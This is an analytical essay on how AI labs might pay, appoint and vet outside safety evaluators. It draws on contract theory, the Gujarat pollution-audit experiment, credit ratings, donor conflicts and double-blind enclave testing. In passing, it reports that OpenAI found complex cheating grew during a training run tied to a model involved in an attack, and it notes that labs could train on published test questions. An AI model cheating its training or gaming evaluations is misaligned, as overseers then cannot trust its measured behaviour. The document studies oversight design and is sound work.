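Higher borrowing costs make screening much more expensive but hardly change the safe advance, which rises only from $0.171 million to $0.180 million across the whole range. The advance is limited by how much the unreliable evaluator could keep. A lab that wants to help evaluators with expensive credit will therefore do more by supplying computing or finding them a cheaper lender than by adjusting the split.

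### Letting evaluators bid

A lab that doesn't know evaluators' costs could fix the success payment and ask evaluators to bid the advance they need. Sun proposes such an auction, in which the lowest bid wins. In the example, if success pays $1.6 million, the reliable evaluator breaks even with an advance of $0.1 million and the unreliable one needs $0.167 million, so the reliable one can bid lower. But if success pays only $1.3 million, the reliable evaluator needs $0.3 million and the unreliable one $0.192 million, so the unreliable one can bid lower. For this to work, the lab still has to know enough to set the success payment above $1.486 million.

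### Moving to a flat fee

Once an evaluator has proved itself, the lab would like to stop paying for screening. Suppliers in Sun's model of repeated dealings don't plan ahead, but a real evaluator might accept a bad first contract to get a better second one.

If the lab promised a flat $1.2 million next time to anyone who accepted the screening contract, an unreliable evaluator would accept it to earn the later $0.9 million profit. The lab should instead offer the flat fee only to an evaluator that found the flaw. The unreliable evaluator then has a 10% chance of that profit, worth $0.09 million. To keep it out, the lab has to cut the first advance to $0.09 million and raise the success payment to $1.614 million, which adds only $0.017 million to the price. The lab could promise two flat-fee contracts after a success, but three would attract the unreliable evaluator even with no advance.

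### What the calculation leaves out

The reliable evaluator breaks even on average, but one time in five it misses the flaw and loses $1.19 million, including the value of the other work it gave up. If it wants an extra $0.1 million on average for taking that risk, the price of screening rises to $0.267 million and the break-even share to 5.3%. If good evaluators with small reserves turn the contract down while well-funded ones accept it, that suggests the risk is deterring them.

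More planted flaws can reduce the risk. Velasevic and colleagues describe a running test that limits how often a good provider goes unpaid. In a version for planted flaws, the evaluator starts with a score of 1, which the lab multiplies by 1.8 for every flaw missed and by 0.8 for every flaw found. The lab withholds payment only if the score reaches 20. An evaluator that finds 80% of flaws on average has at most a 5% chance of losing its payment, however many flaws the lab plants. With eight independent flaws, an evaluator that finds only 10% on average has at least a 96% chance of losing it.

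If whoever judges the answers wrongly accepts about one failed search in eight, evaluators who run low-effort searches get paid often enough to make it impossible to screen them out. Such errors can be expensive on a larger scale. Sullivan (2014) reported in *Report highlights flaws in Work Programme* that a flawed performance measure would probably entitle the programme's contractors to £31 million in incentive payments in one year, compared with about £6 million on an accurate measure. A lab could check its judges by including some answers it knows to be wrong. It should also track the success rate over many contracts. If only 66% of hired evaluators succeed, instead of the expected 80%, about one in five may be unreliable.

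If evaluators know that the lab wrongly withholds one success payment in ten, the lab can attract them by promising $1.651 million instead of $1.486 million. The higher promise restores the evaluator's expected payment, and the lab's expected cost stays the same because it sometimes doesn't pay. Sun's conclusion that the payer should also increase the advance therefore doesn't follow.

Distrust costs the lab more when it is unfounded. If the lab always pays but evaluators expect it to cheat one time in ten, it has to promise the higher success payment and pay it every time, which adds $0.132 million to the cost of screening. Distrustful evaluators may demand a larger advance, or good ones may refuse the work. Placing the success payment with a neutral third party before the work starts would probably cost much less.

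Result-based payment may attract too few applicants. *Payment by results and the voluntary sector* (2014) reports concern that it was keeping British charities out. METR and Apollo Research have ruled out result-based contracts on principle, so offering more money would not bring them in.

A 5% chance that the terms drive away every reliable evaluator, at a net loss to the lab of $5 million, adds $0.25 million to the expected cost of screening. That is more than the original price, and it raises the break-even share to 8.3%. If nobody applied, the lab could not easily tell whether the contract had kept out unreliable evaluators or put off reliable ones. It could ask the evaluators it most wanted why they stayed away, and offer them more support in kind if the reason was money.

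## Deciding who pays and who appoints the evaluator

Paying by results works badly if the lab doesn't want to hear about its flaws. The usual remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. The best test of this remedy was at factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and made false reports grounds for losing their certificates.

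Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees, then about $200–300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of these at random for new rules, which had four parts:

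- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks.

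The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to back-check some of these plants too. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Fewer than a fifth of the back-check readings were in that range.

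Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the soot and dust readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The result also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

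The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. An accurate evaluation of an AI model may likewise change little if nobody is prepared to act on it.

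The experiment was about auditors' honesty and effort, and provides almost no evidence about screening. The regulator invited every certified auditor to take part, and more wanted to than it needed. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The experiment also fixed the amount of the fee, which is different from paying it before the work, so it doesn't show whether auditors needed an advance.

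### What the accuracy bonus added

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Some parts would probably have achieved little alone. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings if there had been no back-checks, and plants could still have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency without random assignment.

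The bonus started a year after the other reforms, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend at the plants under the new rules, but not at the other plants. Since auditors had been understating pollution, the higher readings were probably more accurate. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus helped, but acknowledge that this part of the evidence isn't experimental.

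Other things changed at the same time. The researchers reassigned auditors to plants, and 27 firms took part instead of 18. They also demonstrated the bonus formula using each auditor's own first-year readings, so auditors learned how far off they had been. Reported pollution fell during each year. The researchers think plants were cleaning up, which is plausible. But if newly assigned auditors start out strict and soften as they get to know a plant, reported pollution could have jumped in January even without the bonus.

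The bonus also looks too small to have worked by itself. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing an audit properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. After that extra cost, an honest auditor in the top half had 26,500 rupees left, while one that invented everything and finished in the bottom quarter had 35,000. Auditors must have had another reason to be honest, perhaps fear that the regulator would drop or decertify them if their readings failed the back-checks.

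These terms would not have kept dishonest auditors out, because even the lowest payment was a good return for doing almost nothing. Paying the bottom quarter nothing and everyone else 60,000 rupees would have cost the same on average and left little for auditors who invented readings. But with only four AI evaluators, one would lose its fee every time, even if all of them did good work, so a fixed standard of accuracy would be fairer. The standard should also count every error. The Gujarat formula averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the back-checks, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low.

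### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide in 2015. J-PAL, the research network that worked on the experiment, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. 3ie, which helped fund the study, adds in *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* that auditors receive a predetermined fee and that experts recheck their work. Neither account mentions an accuracy bonus.

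The plants now pay for their audits, whereas the researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves. The state seems to have decided that letting polluters pay does little harm if they can't choose the auditor or change the fee. That may well be right, but J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate audits have been since 2015. Its researchers' later projects in India, including a market in pollution permits and public star ratings for factories, don't test how to pay auditors.

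Duflo and colleagues cautioned that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. They estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### How the best fee depends on who orders the rating

In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Medicare's recovery contractors are close to an exception, since the government hires them to check hospitals. Credit ratings mostly fit the pattern, and even under the 2008 agreement with the rating agencies, banks still chose and paid for their own ratings.

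Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, compare three possible buyers of a rating: the firm that wants finance, the investors who might provide it, and a planner who cares about everyone's interests. The buyer can't see how hard the agency works, so the fee has to give the agency a reason to make an effort, and the best fee for this depends on who is buying. Ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and in both cases more than would be best for society. But investors also use ratings too much, so having them order the ratings isn't clearly better overall.

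An invented AI example gives the same ranking for a simpler reason: each buyer counts only its own losses. Suppose one model in twenty has a flaw that would cause $200 million of damage if nobody found it. The lab would bear $40 million, its business customers $60 million, and other people the remaining $100 million. A basic search finds the flaw half the time. A better search costs $0.8 million more and finds it 80% of the time, and the best search costs another $0.8 million on top of that and finds it 90% of the time.

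| Who gains | Value of moving from 50% to 80% | Value of moving from 80% to 90% | Search it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | Basic |
| Business customers together | $0.9 million | $0.3 million | Better |
| Everyone | $3 million | $1 million | Best |

The customers would buy a more accurate search than the lab would, but not the one that is best for everyone. They might also order too many searches, since they wouldn't bear the lab's cost of delaying a release.

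In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, even the best fee makes the rating agency slow to admit mistakes, because it is hard to reward both a good first rating and an honest correction. An AI evaluator paid a bonus for an accurate first verdict would face a similar problem. METR cut its own estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half after reviewing it. An evaluator that would lose money from such a correction might look less carefully for its own mistakes.

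The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that payment by the rated firm gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or government-sponsored ratings. It cites evidence that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done that while rating all of them too high. When the decision is whether to release an AI model, an evaluator that is too generous to every model is still dangerous, even if it ranks them correctly.

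Duflo and colleagues cite less favourable evidence from Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Who could pay for AI evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the lab and identifies insurers and regulators as deserving particular attention. It recommends no payment model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, and calls for research instead. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or an AI insurance company, so they have a stake in the answer.

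A payer can screen evaluators only if it prefers reliable ones, sees a result that reveals an evaluator's quality, and can advance money to those that need it.

| Payer | Does it want a reliable evaluator? | Can it see a useful result? | Can it pay in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Sometimes | Yes, it can plant flaws itself | Yes |
| Donors | Usually, unless they have a stake in a lab | Rarely without the lab's help | Yes, and they usually do |
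| Insurers | Yes, for harm they would have to pay for | Claims, often years later | Yes |
| Industry levy | Depends on who controls the money | Yes, if labs have to cooperate | Yes, once it has collected the levy |
| Regulator's fund | Usually | Yes, if the law gives it access | Yes, within its budget |
| Business customers | Yes, for harm to themselves | Mainly failures in their own use | Yes, but each would rather another paid |

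If the lab pays, its mixed motives are a drawback, but the work can start immediately. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would put evaluators inside the company to test its newest models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the work directly but said the money should come from a pooled or government source, neither of which exists yet.

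Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a customer, it has good reason to want Anthropic's models to be safe, but if it sells its clients services that rely on those models, it also has a reason to want them to look safe. Accenture could easily survive without Anthropic's money, but its heavy use of Claude Code seems to conflict with Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend on Anthropic operationally.

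An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a direct interest in accurate evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore describes insurers as natural employers for auditors. But this interest stops at the limit of the policy. If a policy covers $500 million and an accident causes $10 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 5% of the loss and has little reason to pay for evaluations that would prevent the rest. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude some AI risks from their policies, which would remove their financial reason to look for flaws that create those risks.

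A lab could also shop for an insurer that charges a low premium because it uses a lenient evaluator. A car insurer that set its premiums too low would soon find out, because claims are frequent. AI accidents are rare, so an insurer might collect premiums for years before discovering the mistake. It could learn sooner by making planted-flaw tests a condition of cover, but the lab would have to agree to them.

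**Business customers.** Many flaws in AI models would directly harm companies that use them in risky work, but each company benefits when another pays to find the flaws. Suppose a $1 million search would save 1,000 customers an average of $2,000 each. The search would save them $2 million in total, but no customer would pay for it alone. A large bank or hospital group might have enough at stake to do so, though it would probably test only the uses that matter to its own business. Customers could instead refuse to buy any model that hasn't been independently evaluated, but then the lab would normally commission the evaluation.

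**A levy or a regulator's fund.** A compulsory levy would prevent labs from leaving the cost to each other, and it could be small. If the leading labs together earned $100 billion in annual revenue, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent funding commitments. But who controls the money matters more than where it comes from. An industry association run by the labs would share their mixed motives. Each lab might want strict tests for its rivals, but if the same evaluator tested everyone, the labs could all agree on lenient tests.

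A regulator's fund is closest to the Gujarat system. A regulator with legal powers could order labs to accept planted flaws and back-checks, then use the results to set evaluators' pay. But it would have its own motives, since a serious flaw in a model it had already approved would embarrass it. Britain already pays for evaluations through its AI Security Institute, which *Frontier AI Auditing* reports has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The institute's own staff do much of the testing, so the government doesn't have to choose a contractor for that work, but it still has to recruit good people and persuade labs to give them access.

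### Donors with ties to the labs

Donors are the easiest source of an advance, and they can still reward good work with another grant. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $8.5 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in April 2025, 18 months before the foundation's larger grant in October 2026. A donor that bases its next grant on earlier work is paying for results after a long delay, but it mostly sees published research, so a well-written report may impress it more than a careful search that found nothing.

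Donors may also have interests in the labs. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving recommends where roughly a third of AI safety funding goes. One of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. These facts don't show that anyone has influenced a grant, but an evaluator that depends on Coefficient Giving might worry about how a harsh report on Anthropic would be received. It would have few other funders to turn to, since *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the money is heavily concentrated.

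The problem may grow as Anthropic's staff become richer. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, posted in March 2026 on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time), reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Share sales were about to turn much of the staff's paper wealth into cash, and some of it could go to AI safety through organisations such as Coefficient Giving. The post raises the question of what happens if a lab's employees become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

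A donor who has pledged shares in a lab but not yet sold them has the clearest conflict of interest. If a foundation expects to receive $1 billion in those shares and a critical report lowers their price by 2%, the foundation will have $20 million less to give away. An evaluator can notice this even if the donor never complains.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to the industry through their funders and staff. For example, Page Hedley, chief executive of the member organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. METR receives money from Longview's pooled funds. Careers like Hedley's are common in a small field and don't show bias, since a former employee may well be one of a lab's harshest critics. But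 they make it harder to find an appointing body with no ties to either side.

Insurers may not be independent of this small circle either. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was its chief operating officer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists his affiliation as the AI Underwriting Company.

After that article, people involved in the Forum referred Bak-Coleman to its AEF-1 standard. He replied in a second article that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. He gave the example of an invented family in which the father invests in a lab that his two children founded. The son gives his shares to his sister, leaves the lab, and sets up an evaluator with money from his father's charity.

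METR has gone further than AEF-1 in some ways, such as by refusing donations that lab employees make or direct. Its earlier rule appears to have been looser. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes a limit that excluded senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of METR's total funding. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research. Its published list of supporters is varied and doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

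This is a good answer to the claim in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* that AI safety has no safeguards against such conflicts, but it doesn't fully cover money that passes through a fund. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, the employee hasn't clearly directed the donation. METR could close this gap by asking funds how much of their money comes from lab staff or lab shares, and publishing the answer. Evaluators could also cap the share of their budget that comes from any one donor, though smaller groups might find this hard.

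### Appointing an evaluator the lab didn't choose

No law or pledge described so far takes the choice of evaluator away from AI labs. The EU's code of practice lets the companies that sign it choose their evaluators. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, says companies pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That commitment doesn't specify who appoints or pays them.

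A random draw like Gujarat's would be difficult with so few AI evaluators. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, all able to take the same standard measurements, whereas AI evaluators specialise. If a lab needed a test for deception and only two evaluators could do it well, a draw between them would do little to prevent favouritism and would pick the worse one half the time. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator certainly does at an AI lab. An independent body could instead choose the evaluator for its skills and appoint it for two or three years. That body would still have to tell good evaluators from bad ones, as the lab does now, but it wouldn't have the lab's reasons to prefer a lenient one.

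Labs would also need a strong reason to accept an evaluator they hadn't chosen. In Gujarat, a plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the study filed none in a given year, some claiming to be exempt. AI labs take part voluntarily, so a lab that disliked its evaluator could withdraw, or accept the evaluator but give it very little access. The appointing body should therefore set the access as well as the fee.

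If a government collected the money from labs and appointed the evaluators, some evaluators that now refuse labs' money might take part. METR already accepts funding from Britain's AI Security Institute, and a compulsory levy would give a lab no more influence over METR than the lab's ordinary taxes do. METR might still refuse a bonus for finding planted flaws.

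## Telling evaluators apart without putting their fee at risk

A lab can still test an evaluator that, like METR and Apollo Research, refuses every result-based fee. The lab would naturally start with whatever is easiest to check, such as a certificate or earlier publications, then set a trial, ask a second evaluator, and finally rely on its own experience of working with the first.

### Certificates

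"AI assurance", the British term for testing and checking AI systems, covers much more than testing frontier models. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts at least 524 companies in this market and finds that the quality of what they sell is unclear. Some bodies certify skills in AI assurance, but buyers can't easily tell how good those certificates are, and none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

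The government considered three remedies: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular methods (such as an audit for bias), or accrediting firms.

Certifying methods would make services more consistent, but it can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Certification also fixes a method at one point in time and, according to the roadmap, could give the impression that experts agree on best practice when they don't. AI labs release new models so often that a test could be out of date by the time it is certified.

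Firms are difficult to accredit because they offer such different services and few standards exist to judge them by. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. UKAS would check the certifiers and the certifiers would check a company's procedures, but neither would check whether anyone at the company can find a hidden flaw in a model.

The government therefore chose to start with individuals, and progress has been slow. In *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, BCS, the institute for IT professionals, describes the group it leads to prepare the new profession. The group started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. It is writing a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assurance work requires, and a description of the information providers need from their clients. techUK's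 *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* (2026) calls these the building blocks for a future certification scheme. The industry association's *One year on* (2026) found that there was still no agreed skills framework or professional body that September. The £11 million innovation fund was only then opening for applications, although the roadmap had promised to open it in spring 2026.

A lab hiring an evaluator in 2027 will probably have no recognised British certificate to ask for. Even a good certificate would mainly show that an evaluator met a minimum standard. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would presumably all qualify, so it wouldn't help a lab choose between them, though it might well help a hospital choosing among hundreds of unfamiliar firms. A certificate is also weak evidence of honesty, since Gujarat's certified auditors still reported false readings when polluters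 hired them.

Certificates can also keep small evaluators out. If a certificate costs $60,000 and an evaluator makes a profit of $20,000 on each job, the evaluator needs three jobs to recover the cost. For an evaluator with 20 jobs, the certificate would take 15% of the profit.

### Published methods

A lab can learn more from an evaluator's earlier reports if they describe the work in enough detail. ISED, Canada's industry department, says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that disclosure should let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says reports increasingly need to include the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods used to bring out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. METR caught its own overestimate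 for GPT-5.4 through checks on its results.

Lab staff can read the reports in a few days. They can then identify an evaluator that used too small a token budget or never looked at the transcripts, but only if the evaluator admits it. Careless evaluators can describe careful work they didn't do, and AI makes this easy. Publishing the test questions would allow a better check, but labs could then train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little.

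Good publications in one area also don't prove competence in another. METR's reports show how it measures a model's abilities, but not how well it protects a lab's secrets. METR disclosed that attackers systematically probed its public systems in 2026 and also stole a key to public models. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. The disclosure suggests METR is candid, but a lab would still want to inspect METR's security before sending it anything confidential.

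### A paid trial on known cases

A lab can run a trial in which it gives each candidate evaluator a few old cases where it already knows what is wrong with the models, so it can mark their answers. It pays each candidate a flat fee whatever they find, and uses the results to award the main contract.

Suppose the trial contains five known flaws and an evaluator must find at least three to pass. If success on each flaw is independent of the others, an evaluator that finds 80% of such flaws passes 94% of the time, and one that finds 20% passes 6% of the time. Testing four candidates at $50,000 each costs $200,000. In the earlier example, screening through the fee added a similar amount, $165,000, to a first assessment. After either kind of screening, the lab can pay the winner a flat fee.

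The trial has two advantages over a result-based fee. Evaluators don't have to know how good they are, since the lab measures it directly, and a small evaluator doesn't have to finance a search that may earn nothing. Unreliable evaluators will apply too, because they get $50,000 whatever happens, but the lab can limit what it spends on them by inviting only candidates whose published work looks competent.

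No frontier lab seems to have published such a trial. Apollo Research came close to proposing one in July 2026, when it argued that outsiders should examine how a model changes during training as well as the finished model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Apollo suggested piloting this on an outdated training run, or on the data between two nearby versions of a model that differ on a measure related to scheming. A lab that had already studied the old run could compare Apollo's findings with its own.

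One of OpenAI's training runs might have been a suitable test case. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI looked back and found that complex cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the model responsible. But OpenAI has published this finding, so candidate evaluators would now know what to look for. A lab that wants to use its past mistakes as test cases has to keep some of them confidential for at least a while, which conflicts with telling the public about them promptly.

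The pilots that Apollo and Transluce agreed with OpenAI are trials in a looser sense, because OpenAI can't check most of what the teams report against known answers. But the pilots cover live work, so OpenAI will see how the teams behave and whether they protect its secrets.

Known cases also bias the trial, because somebody has already found them. If the lab's own staff found them, the trial favours evaluators who think like those staff, but the lab hires outsiders partly to find what its staff overlooked. Planted flaws have a similar problem, since the lab has to think of them first. The lab could reduce this bias by including flaws that outsiders discovered after release.

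Evaluators may also send their best people to the trial and their juniors to the main job. The lab can name the staff in the contract, but it can't easily make them work as hard once the trial is over.

### A second evaluator on the same question

When real work has no answer key, the lab can ask more than one evaluator the same question and compare their answers. This works best with many small judgements, because when serious flaws are rare, even a careless evaluator will usually agree with the others that a model is clean.

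Suppose two evaluators each grade the same 1,000 answers from a model as harmful or harmless. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 95 answers. If the second is right only 80% of the time, they disagree on about 230. The lab can tell from the higher number that at least one of them is doing poor work, but not which. A third evaluator that is right 95% of the time would disagree with the first on about 95 answers and with the second on about 230, so the lab would have reason to suspect the second. But if two of the three share a blind spot, the lab may wrongly suspect the best evaluator.

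The lab doesn't have to pay for three full assessments, since a few hundred shared answers would be enough to detect differences this large. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. If evaluators send their questions through the lab's ordinary interface, the lab could see the questions and prepare its next model for them. If the lab instead gives several evaluators a copy of the model, it risks losing control of the model.

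In August 2026 Google took part in a pilot that avoided most of this choice. AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has led AVERI since it launched that January. The questions came from an unused set that MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, had kept private. AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see AVERI's questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

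The test ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted and hidden from the machine's owner. Google and AVERI first had to approve the code that would run there. The encrypted weights and questions entered only after the hardware had certified that it was running this code. Google could black out parts of its code to protect trade secrets. Those parts could call only functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. They couldn't send the questions out, so AVERI could approve them without reading them. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

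MINT Research describes three limits acknowledged in the pilot's technical report. The team couldn't inspect or restrict all of Google's code. Google's services signed the hardware's certificate, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the check. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published version. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment, so the pilot doesn't show what a buyer would be charged.

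The enclave makes it hard for Google to learn the questions or run anything other than the agreed code, but it doesn't check whether AVERI chose good questions or graded the answers well. Outsiders can't judge the questions or the grading because AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score.

A second evaluator could have provided that check, and the pilot nearly had one. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with the same software, which OpenMined makes. But Singapore used its own questions, about harmful content in a local context, so any difference between the two results could come from the questions. Next time, MLCommons could give both institutes the same reserve questions and compare their grades, without Google seeing the questions.

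The technology has improved quickly. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of public data. The 2026 test used a commercial model and real private questions, but it ran on one processor. The largest models need many processors, and the team's next goal is enclaves that span several machines. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that would also use enclaves to let customers verify that the model answering them complies with the audit, so that a lab couldn't have one model tested and sell another.

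Labs currently have little interest in overlapping work. OpenAI published its principles for outside evaluators in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that the company expects several evaluators to take different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. This lets them examine more for the same money, but OpenAI can't compare evaluators that never examine the same thing. It could keep most of the benefit and still compare them by having them all do the same small part of the work.

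### Learning from repeated dealings

After several jobs, the lab has its own record of the evaluator. Sun extends the model of advances and result-based pay to repeated jobs. The supplier's quality stays fixed, and both sides see the result of each round. The payer uses Bayes' rule to combine its earlier beliefs about the supplier with the new result, then offers the contract that would be best if the next round were the only one. As the payer becomes surer of the supplier's quality, it has less reason to screen. Sun concludes that the advance rises from round to round until it covers all the working money, and the result-based part shrinks to zero.

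A lab that pays a flat fee could learn which evaluators are reliable in the same way, by planting a flaw in each job. Suppose it thinks a new evaluator has a 50% chance of being reliable. As in the earlier example, a reliable evaluator finds the flaw 80% of the time and an unreliable one finds it 10% of the time.

| What the lab has seen | Chance that the evaluator is unreliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
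| One flaw found | 11% |
| Two flaws found | 1.5% |
| One found, then one missed | 36% |

In that example, using the fee to screen evaluators was worth its price if the chance of hiring an unreliable one was above 3.3%. The lab would therefore no longer need to do so after an evaluator found two flaws in a row. But if the evaluator found the first flaw and missed the second, the lab should become much more cautious again.

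Sun's proof doesn't allow for this kind of reversal. It assumes that the ratio (1 − F)/f never rises at any level of quality, where F is the probability the payer gives to the supplier being at or below that level and f is the density there. This implies that the payer never becomes more optimistic, because the chance that the supplier is better than any given level can only fall or stay the same. The proof therefore covers a supplier that keeps disappointing, but it stops applying as soon as the supplier does well. Under Bayes' rule, the payer's possible updated beliefs must average out to the current belief, so the assumption can hold after every possible result only if the results teach the payer nothing.

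Sun's end point is still right, but for a simpler reason. A payer that already knows the supplier's quality has nothing left to screen for, so it can pay a flat fee in advance. The steady rise toward that point is unproven, and real relationships probably move in both directions.

### From short tests to staff inside the lab

METR's relationship with the labs has deepened much as we would expect from Sun's model. METR lists at least a dozen evaluations in partnership with labs between March 2023, when it reported on GPT-4 and Claude, and September 2026. In October 2025 it went beyond testing models and reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks of its models, using unredacted internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies, and they gave METR access to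 their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release anything. By autumn, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic.

The labs were increasing METR's access, though, and had no result-based payment to reduce. Access also exposes the labs' secrets, so they may have been learning more about whether they could trust METR to be discreet than about whether it was good at finding flaws.

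Access didn't grow steadily either. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 than it had for the earlier o1. After the Hugging Face attack in summer 2026, METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the models' behaviour. The larger commitments that autumn came after the attack and the criticism it brought, so public pressure may explain them better than anything OpenAI had learned about METR's skill.

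### What a long record can hide

Sun assumes that the payer learns something about quality in every round. In most AI evaluations the lab doesn't, because it never finds out what the evaluator missed. Suppose the lab plants no flaws, 5% of models have a serious flaw, and evaluators do as well on real flaws as on planted ones. A reliable evaluator then reports nothing serious on 96% of models, and an unreliable one on 99.5%. If the lab initially thought there was a 50% chance that the evaluator was reliable, it should lower that to 41% after ten clean reports in a row. In practice, those reports would probably make most labs trust the evaluator more. An evaluator can become well known this way with almost no evidence that it is good at finding flaws.

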